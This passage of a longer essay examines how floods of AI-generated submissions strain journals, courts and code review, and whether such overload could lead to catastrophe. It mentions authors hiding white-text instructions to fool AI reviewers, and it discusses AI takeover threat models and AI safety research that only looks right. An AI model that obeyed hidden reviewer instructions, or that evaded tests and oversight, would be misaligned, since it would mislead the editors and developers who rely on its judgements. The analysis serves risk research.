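This would restore a little of the effort that writing used to take, which might be enough to stop someone who sends hundreds of papers. It would not show whether the typist had understood the text. Evancz acknowledges privacy and security obstacles, and people who dictate because they can't type would need an alternative.

Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. Such a rule might appeal to a server like engrXiv, where submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200 (engrXiv, 2025). They often came from "independent researchers" without an affiliation who may not be real people, and the staff can't easily tell them from real independent researchers. A rule that requires contacts or an affiliation blocks the fake researchers, but it also blocks real ones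 who have neither, including, perhaps, some researchers in poor countries.

Anonymity is harder to protect. A whistleblower or someone reporting an abusive employer may need to hide from the institution that receives the message. Even if a proof-of-personhood credential conceals her name, she has to trust the organisation that issued it and kept a copy of her passport. None of the evidence on AI flooding discussed here comes from a channel that introduced proof of personhood, so its effect on volume and on such senders is unknown.

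### Machines that check the evidence

Filters, quotas, fees and identity checks reduce the number of submissions. AI could instead increase the capacity to check them. A program can look up every reference in a paper, run the attached code, and recompute the statistics from the authors' data. It can also translate a proof into Lean for an exact check. You et al. cite recent work on automatically comparing a paper with its code, and they want machine reviewers to produce results that a person can inspect. For example, if the program reports that the code gives an accuracy of 71% where the paper states 81%, a human reviewer can confirm the mistake in a few minutes.

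Suppose a conference gets 300 papers, each needs four hours of checking, and its reviewers have 400 hours in total. The verification pressure is 300 × 4 ÷ 400 = 3. If software does the mechanical half of the work, two hours per paper remain and the pressure falls to 1.5.

Many AI reviewers instead aim to write the review or predict the score that a person would give. You et al. think this is the wrong goal, since human scores already reflect hurried judgements of how a paper looks. A model that learns to predict these scores learns the same shortcuts. The conference in the example could then score all 300 papers, but nobody would have run any more code or checked any more proofs.

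Authors could also use the same model before they submit. Suppose its score equals a paper's true quality plus a random error that changes whenever the author rewords the text. An author who generates 50 versions and submits the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about 2.2 standard deviations of that error without changing the research. The real gain would be smaller, because the errors would not be fully independent across versions. This is much harder to do with human reviewers, because a journal doesn't let authors try out 50 versions.

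### Trials with authors and attempts to cheat

Some trials of AI reviewing have gone well. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) reports on trials of Google's Paper Assistant Tool at two 2026 conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. The feedback was helpful according to 92.1% of participants, and 87.3% said it made their papers clearer. Among participants with theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. That last figure is the most impressive, because people are unlikely to spend an hour fixing something that wasn't wrong. At AAAI, a general AI conference, most participating authors found AI reviews useful and preferred them to human ones. They may have preferred them partly for their tone or length, so the preference doesn't show that the AI reviews were more accurate.

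These authors had good reason to use the advice honestly, because they wanted to find mistakes before anyone else did and could ignore bad suggestions. But an author whose paper depends on the machine's verdict has a reason to deceive it. In a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, an AI assistant checked whether papers met the conference's checklist. It improved compliance, You and colleagues report, but authors could get past it with invented justifications. An author can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in white text on a white page. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, Science News, 2026) likewise presents AI as a possible answer to the crisis in peer review, but one with problems of its own.

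Wu's own experiment compared AI and human reviews of 20 papers on computer architecture. His software chose ten AI reviewers from 200 invented characters with different specialities and habits. It then grouped similar comments and ranked them by seriousness and by how many reviewers raised them. The AI reviews covered a significant fraction of the problems in the human reviews and raised others. Each AI reviewer wrote five to ten comments, so a paper received 50 to 100 before the grouping. An author can work through that many, but an editor with hundreds of papers might have to check the AI reviews as well.

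Human reviewing is so slow that even partial help from AI would be valuable. Wu writes that committee members at a leading conference in his field each review about 15 papers, spending roughly a day on each, and that submissions have grown by 30% to 50% in a year. If AI saved a quarter of the time spent on each paper, a reviewer could handle 20 papers in the same period, which would absorb a 33% rise in submissions, or about one year's growth.

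### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

Two checks are much better than one only if they tend to miss different errors. Suppose AI writes 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious error, and a checker misses 20% of such errors. Twenty bad papers get through. A second checker that also misses 20%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, reduces this to four.

Suppose instead that the checkers resemble the model that wrote the papers, and half of the 100 errors lie in a blind spot they all share. The first checker misses all 50 of those and 20% of the other 50, so 60 bad papers get through. A second checker reduces the number only to 52, and further copies cannot bring it below 50. An editor who sees ten approvals may feel very confident, even though the last nine checkers together caught only ten more errors.

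Wu's experiment shows how easily such a dependence can enter. Claude models wrote the reviews, and another Claude model rated how well they matched the human reviews. If that model was more likely to count a point as matching when a related model had made it, the ratings would be too high. Nothing in the study particularly suggests this happened, but comparing the ratings with human ratings would have been a stronger test.

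Shared mistakes can also harm good work. Suppose an unusual but correct paper has a 70% chance of rejection at any one journal, and each journal's reviewers decide independently. The chance that five journals all reject it is

0.7^5 ≈ 17%.

If all five rely on the same model and that model would reject the paper, the chance that all five reject it is 100%. Human reviewers share fashions and prejudices too, so their decisions are never fully independent. But if a few AI companies supplied most of the world's reviewers, rejection could become far more uniform than it is now.

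Using models from different developers should help, though those models learn from much of the same text. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement are safer, such as running code, repeating a measurement or verifying a proof in Lean. Editors could also plant known errors in test papers to measure how often the writer and the checker make the same mistakes. This would miss errors that nobody thought to plant, which may be the ones that matter most.

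### Which channels have recovered

Remedies have worked where a wrong rejection does little harm or where an exact check exists. Email filters have worked for decades, and few people hear the AI tracks that Deezer leaves out of its recommendations. Formal proof lets mathematicians and programmers accept far more output than they could read. In these cases the fifth premise is false, even though volume is still high.

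Elsewhere, institutions have kept going by shifting part of the burden onto honest users. arXiv makes productive laboratories wait and newcomers find an endorser. Curl no longer pays the people who find real flaws in it. *Clarkesworld* is a milder case, because Clarke bears most of the burden himself. These services have become less open or less generous, so the measures have only partly restored the balance.

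The case that AI could cause large harm through volume is strongest for institutions such as courts and medical journals, which must judge unique items from strangers and can do serious harm by rejecting a good one. Better machine checking is the most promising remedy there, but the successful trials involved authors who wanted to find their own mistakes. Nobody yet knows how well the same tools would screen submissions from people trying to get past them. Fees and proof of personhood also haven't had a real test against a flood of AI submissions.

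## Whether overload could grow into a catastrophe

Too much AI output has taken time and money from courts, journals and software projects and made them less open, but this harm is far from a catastrophe. Even if it spread to most of the institutions a country depends on, the damage to society would be lasting but in principle repairable. Researchers could recheck a literature full of errors, for example, though it might take them decades. Nobody could reverse mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Anyone who thinks overload could cause a catastrophe therefore has to explain how repairable damage becomes irreversible.

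People have suggested three main ways that overload could grow into a catastrophe. Several AI harms might make one another worse until civilisation collapses. A flood of plausible fakes might ruin the response to a pandemic, a war or a financial panic. Or AI developers might build a dangerous system by mistake because they can't check all the work their systems produce.

### Small harms that add up

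In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system suddenly wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from accumulative ones. Accumulative risks build through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

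Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

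Mass-produced fakes cause part of the weakening in this story. But the final attack, which shuts down grids on three continents at once, takes skill and coordination, even if the attackers do some of it by overwhelming computers with traffic.

Damage builds up without limit only if people repair it too slowly. Suppose AI adds 2 units of damage a year and people repair 10% of the outstanding damage each year. The total then stops growing at

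2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 units,

because at that point the repairs equal the new damage. If overload also slows repairs to 4% a year, the total levels off at 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 units. A society that would collapse at 40 units survives in the first case but not in the second. So the accumulative view needs AI to damage people's ability to recover, as well as the things they have to repair.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales explains how it might. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. His argument then makes three claims:

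- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
- These harms will make one another much worse.
- Together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Bales wants to show only that this outcome deserves attention as a possibility, and he doesn't predict that it will happen. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a mission could fail.

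For the second claim, he describes four ways AI could weaken a society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and leave governments less able to act. Rich people could buy protection from the harms and lose interest in fixing them. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are. Finally, dealing with many harms at once could use up the people and money available, as Covid did to Britain's health services, which had little spare capacity at the peaks. A long series of disasters can also leave people too worn out to respond well.

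That last mechanism is closest to verification pressure. Suppose a government can handle 10 serious incidents a month, and cyberattacks, disinformation and accidents each cause 5. It can handle all the incidents from any two of these problems, but the three together cause 15, so 5 go unanswered every month. Someone who studied each problem separately would conclude that the government could cope.

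Harms can also reduce one another. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI might make governments more capable. He leaves these possibilities aside because he is studying how things could go badly, so his paper is a better guide to how a collapse might happen than to how likely it is.

### From crisis to catastrophe

Bales suggests three ways interacting harms could end in existential catastrophe, and calls each speculative. Extreme power could pass to a few people, companies or states that then keep it. Societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue poor measures of what people want, and then be unable to take back control. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to stop them. He adds in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

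The possibility of a takeover matters most for the volume argument because overload might reduce how much intelligence a takeover requires. If overload and other harms had already weakened a society, an AI system would need less ability to defeat it. It would still need considerable ability and a reason to try, and Bales assumes throughout that AI will come to match or exceed people at many tasks.

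The step from severe crisis to permanent ruin is the weakest link in this route. Evidence from courts and journals supports the claim that AI causes harms, and gives some support to the claim that they use up a shared capacity to respond. It says almost nothing about whether people could recover. Suppose someone gives the three claims chances of 90%, 60% and 2%, each assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of catastrophe is

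0.9 × 0.6 × 0.02 ≈ 1%.

Even complete certainty about the first two claims would raise this probability only to 2%. More evidence of overload can't raise it above that unless the evidence also raises the estimate for the last claim.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, so trouble in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid did. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because countries recovered and used the same connections that spread the disease to share research and vaccines.

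She also considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complicated to predict. She responds by proposing better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. This would at least produce evidence on whether repairs are keeping up. But the bodies would need to be able to check what they receive, and they could face the same overload as everyone else.

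### When institutions hand their work to AI

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) go further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the press and democracy. They worry more about these institutions' own use of AI than about what people send in.

They argue that AI does three kinds of damage even when it works as its designers intended. People who leave difficult work to AI lose the skill to do it, and stop passing that skill on to newer colleagues. Automated decisions remove the moments when someone might have reflected, objected or taken responsibility. And people who deal with machines instead of one another lose the relationships and shared purpose that help an institution adapt.

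Overload could push institutions to rely more on AI. A tribunal with a growing backlog has a reason to let AI summarise claims and draft decisions, and reviewers already let AI write about a fifth of the reviews at one leading machine-learning conference. If staff then lose the ability to judge cases themselves, fewer people will be able to step in when AI gets something wrong. Hartzog and Silbey's argument doesn't depend on overload, since an institution with no backlog could still adopt AI to save money.

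Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that the critics he is answering never say what they are comparing AI with. In a summary of his response, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to measure AI against ideal courts and universities, while real ones often fall short. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. For example, an imperfect chatbot is worse than a good lawyer, but many people with legal problems would otherwise get no help.

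The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship. He thinks Perlman's question partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are right to look at the habits and relationships inside institutions as well as the services they deliver. But he doubts that AI started the decline and thinks it may be speeding it up. Trust in institutions had been falling for years, and he gives the example of *The New York Times* in 2020, when the publisher gave in to reporters who objected to the opinion editor's decisions, even though they had no authority over that editor.

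If Horwitz is right, it will be hard to tell how much of any further decline AI causes. Hartzog and Silbey also rely mainly on theories of how institutions work, and don't measure how fast particular courts or universities are getting worse. Their argument ends with the breakdown of institutions, so even if they are correct about everything, someone would still have to show that this breakdown leads to mass death or a permanent loss of control.

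### What civilisation has already survived

Holden Karnofsky argues that a huge population of AI copies could cause a catastrophe, but he thinks slower social harms probably wouldn't. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he writes that civilisation has been through world wars and dramatic changes in how people live and communicate without seeming to come very close to collapse. He accepts that misinformation and mass unemployment are real concerns, but says that if they were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries instead.

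Karnofsky's view is partly a judgement about where effort does the most good. He points out that it is easy to put a lot of effort into preparing for future problems that never arrive, or that arrive in a different form. He wants to reserve that effort for dangers large enough to matter for billions of years. Someone could agree with him about priorities and still think overload will do serious damage.

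His historical evidence is useful but limited. If the chance of collapse had been 3% a year, the chance of surviving a century would have been only

0.97^100 ≈ 5%,

so an average risk that high is unlikely. But at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100 ≈ 37%, which is not surprising at all. A century without a collapse therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. It also can't say much about a danger that didn't exist for most of that century.

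The history is stronger evidence against the idea that severe damage is permanent. The world wars destroyed cities, governments and economies, doing far more damage than AI overload has, and the countries involved largely rebuilt within a few decades. Kasirzadeh could reply that a worldwide failure would leave nobody outside to help. That would make recovery slower and harder, but not necessarily impossible.

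### Warnings lost in an emergency

An emergency might leave people too little time to recover. This is a concern about epistemic security, roughly a society's ability to find out what is true and act on it. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, people can hardly tell fakes from authentic documents, and even messages that seem to come from friends may be false. This loss of trust matters most once the power fails, because people then need reliable instructions.

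Overload could cause a catastrophe by delaying the response to a real emergency. If warnings of the emergency arrived among many plausible fakes, officials might take longer to find the true ones, or the public might no longer believe official advice. The emergency could then grow until nobody could contain it.

Even a short delay can matter. If infections double every three days, six extra days of sorting reports mean

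2^(6÷3) = 4 times as many cases,

and twelve days mean 16 times as many. The same delay would matter far less for a slow problem, such as a gradual rise in pollution.

Officials, however, can check facts without relying on anonymous messages. A health agency that hears rumours of a new disease can call the 40 largest hospitals in the region. At ten minutes a call, one person could finish in less than a working day, and a million fake posts wouldn't make the calls any longer. Armed forces rely on their own radar and satellites, so someone would have to break into those systems to fake an attack, which takes access and skill more than volume. The weakest part of this route is therefore the assumption that the people in charge depend on open channels.

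The public is easier to reach with fakes. Suppose 10,000 people have to leave a valley before a flood, and 90% of them would normally follow an official warning. If fakes have made people more suspicious and only 80% follow it, the number who stay behind doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. Many people could die as a result. But the effect depends on how much trust people lose, and experiments with false headlines found a drop in trust in news but didn't test whether people would obey an evacuation order. The disaster would also have to be enormous for this difference to become a catastrophe for a whole civilisation.

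Financial panics are unusual because a false claim can become true when people act on it. A customer who doesn't believe a rumour about her bank may still withdraw her money if she expects others to believe it. A bank that keeps enough cash for a tenth of its deposits will run out once customers try to withdraw more than that, even if its loans are sound. Fakes could therefore cause a run without convincing most people. But a single rumour could do the same if it reached enough customers. Authorities can also remove the reason to run by lending the bank money or guaranteeing its deposits. A lasting disaster would require the authorities to fail at many banks at once.

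Two real cases resemble parts of this route. The unverifiable paper that interrupted the World Health Organization's hydroxychloroquine trial disrupted the response to a pandemic, but it was a single paper. Curl's month without security reports resulted from volume, but no emergency happened in that time. Neither case combines a flood of material, a lost warning and a disaster, so the argument for this route rests mostly on hypothetical scenarios.

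### Code that engineers no longer write

AI could also overload the people who build AI. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), which describes the company's filing to sell shares to the public. From July through September, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes.

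The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that entered Anthropic's main software in May, up from a few percent in February 2025. Engineers were then producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

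Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review this work. But suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code. At the same pace, 45 times as much code would take 45 hours a day. If she did nothing else for eight hours, she would still read only

8 ÷ 45 ≈ 18%

of it. The company could reduce the reading by having people check only the most important changes, and some of the extra code may be tests or other material that needs less attention. Still, people can't be reviewing most of it as closely as they once did.

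Claude also does much of the code review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before it goes in, and that some people at the company already see human review as a bottleneck. The company says its staff don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is, but many thought it worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

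A Claude reviewer may share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code. This matters less for most code, because a serious mistake makes a program crash, slow down or give visibly wrong results. Mistakes in safety tests can be harder to notice. If a program meant to test a new model on 1,000 dangerous requests skips 300 of them because of a bug, it will probably report fewer failures than it should, and nothing will crash. Montoro writes that Claude already helps with the company's automated evaluations and safety audits, so a mistake of this kind could affect the checks that are supposed to catch other mistakes.

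None of this shows that Anthropic has missed a serious flaw. An AI reviewer that never gets tired may catch more bugs than hurried engineers did, and people can still examine the safety tests more closely than ordinary code. But the amount of work seems likely to grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards AI that designs its own successor without human help. The company says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

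### Safety research that only looks right

The researcher Abram Demski described in early 2025 how such a process might end badly. Developers ask an AI system how to make more powerful systems safe, and it gives them a convincing answer that is wrong. They adopt the answer and feel confident enough to build a much more intelligent system, which doesn't share their goals. By the time they discover the mistake, they can no longer control the new system. Demski built on an argument by John Wentworth, who thinks this kind of failure is more likely than one in which the first powerful systems deliberately deceive their developers.

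Demski worries most that AI is becoming convincing faster than it is becoming truthful. He watched a developer try a tool that built whole applications from a short description. The first simple examples seemed like magic, but the developer's excitement faded over a few hours as the tool failed at harder ones. Demski expects the same disappointment with later systems to take months or years. If developers rely on a safety method during that time, they may build the next system before learning that the method doesn't work.

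He also drew on his experience with mathematics. Chatbots gave him proofs that looked reasonable but assumed what they were supposed to prove, and newer models mostly made the holes harder to find. That example is now out of date, because AI has since proved famous conjectures, with a computer checking every step. Safety research still lacks an equally reliable check because, as Demski wrote, researchers don't yet have a good formal account of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of the problem.

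One critic replied that AI that produces slop is weak AI. If its safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail in the same way, so the dangerous successor would never be built. Making AI less prone to slop would mean making it more capable, which would bring the danger closer.

Demski answered that people can quickly test whether a change improves a system in the short term, but not whether it will keep a system safe in the long term. Suppose an AI proposes 200 ways to make a model more capable and 200 ways to make it safer, and only 20 of each work. Developers can test the capability ideas within days and discard nearly all the failures. If they have to judge the safety ideas by how convincing they sound, and the bad ones sound as convincing as the good ones, about nine in ten of those they adopt will be useless. The same AI could therefore speed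 up development while contributing little to safety.

This argument answers the claim that slop and dangerous progress can't go together, though it may overstate the contrast. Developers can run some useful short-term safety tests, such as checking whether a model lies or tries to escape a test environment. Those tests become less informative if a future system behaves differently once it is more powerful or knows that nobody can stop it.

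The critic also doubted that bad safety research would change what developers do. He thought building a superintelligent system is easier than building a safe one, because developers can learn from failed attempts at superintelligence. They may therefore build it before anyone has solved the safety problem, whether their AI assistants give them wrong answers or admit that they don't know. Some researchers already believe, without any help from AI, that they have a solution. Demski thought an honest "I don't know" would be much better than a convincing wrong answer, but he accepted that this depends on developers caring what their systems tell them.

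That makes the developers' decision the weakest link. Commercial pressure gives them a strong reason to continue regardless of the safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. But Anthropic has also called for a way to pause development worldwide and verify that everyone complies. If a company would stop on seeing clear danger, research that wrongly found none could mislead it into continuing, but a company determined to continue would do so anyway.

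Hundreds of AI-written safety results could make a mistake harder to catch, and a good idea from outside might get lost among them. But a decision to build a more powerful system might depend on only ten of those results, and researchers would have time to examine all ten. They might still accept a wrong answer because the subject is hard, and one wrong answer could be enough to lead to a catastrophe. The harm itself would come from a later system more intelligent than the people trying to control it, so in this scenario volume can contribute to a catastrophe but can't cause one without superior intelligence.
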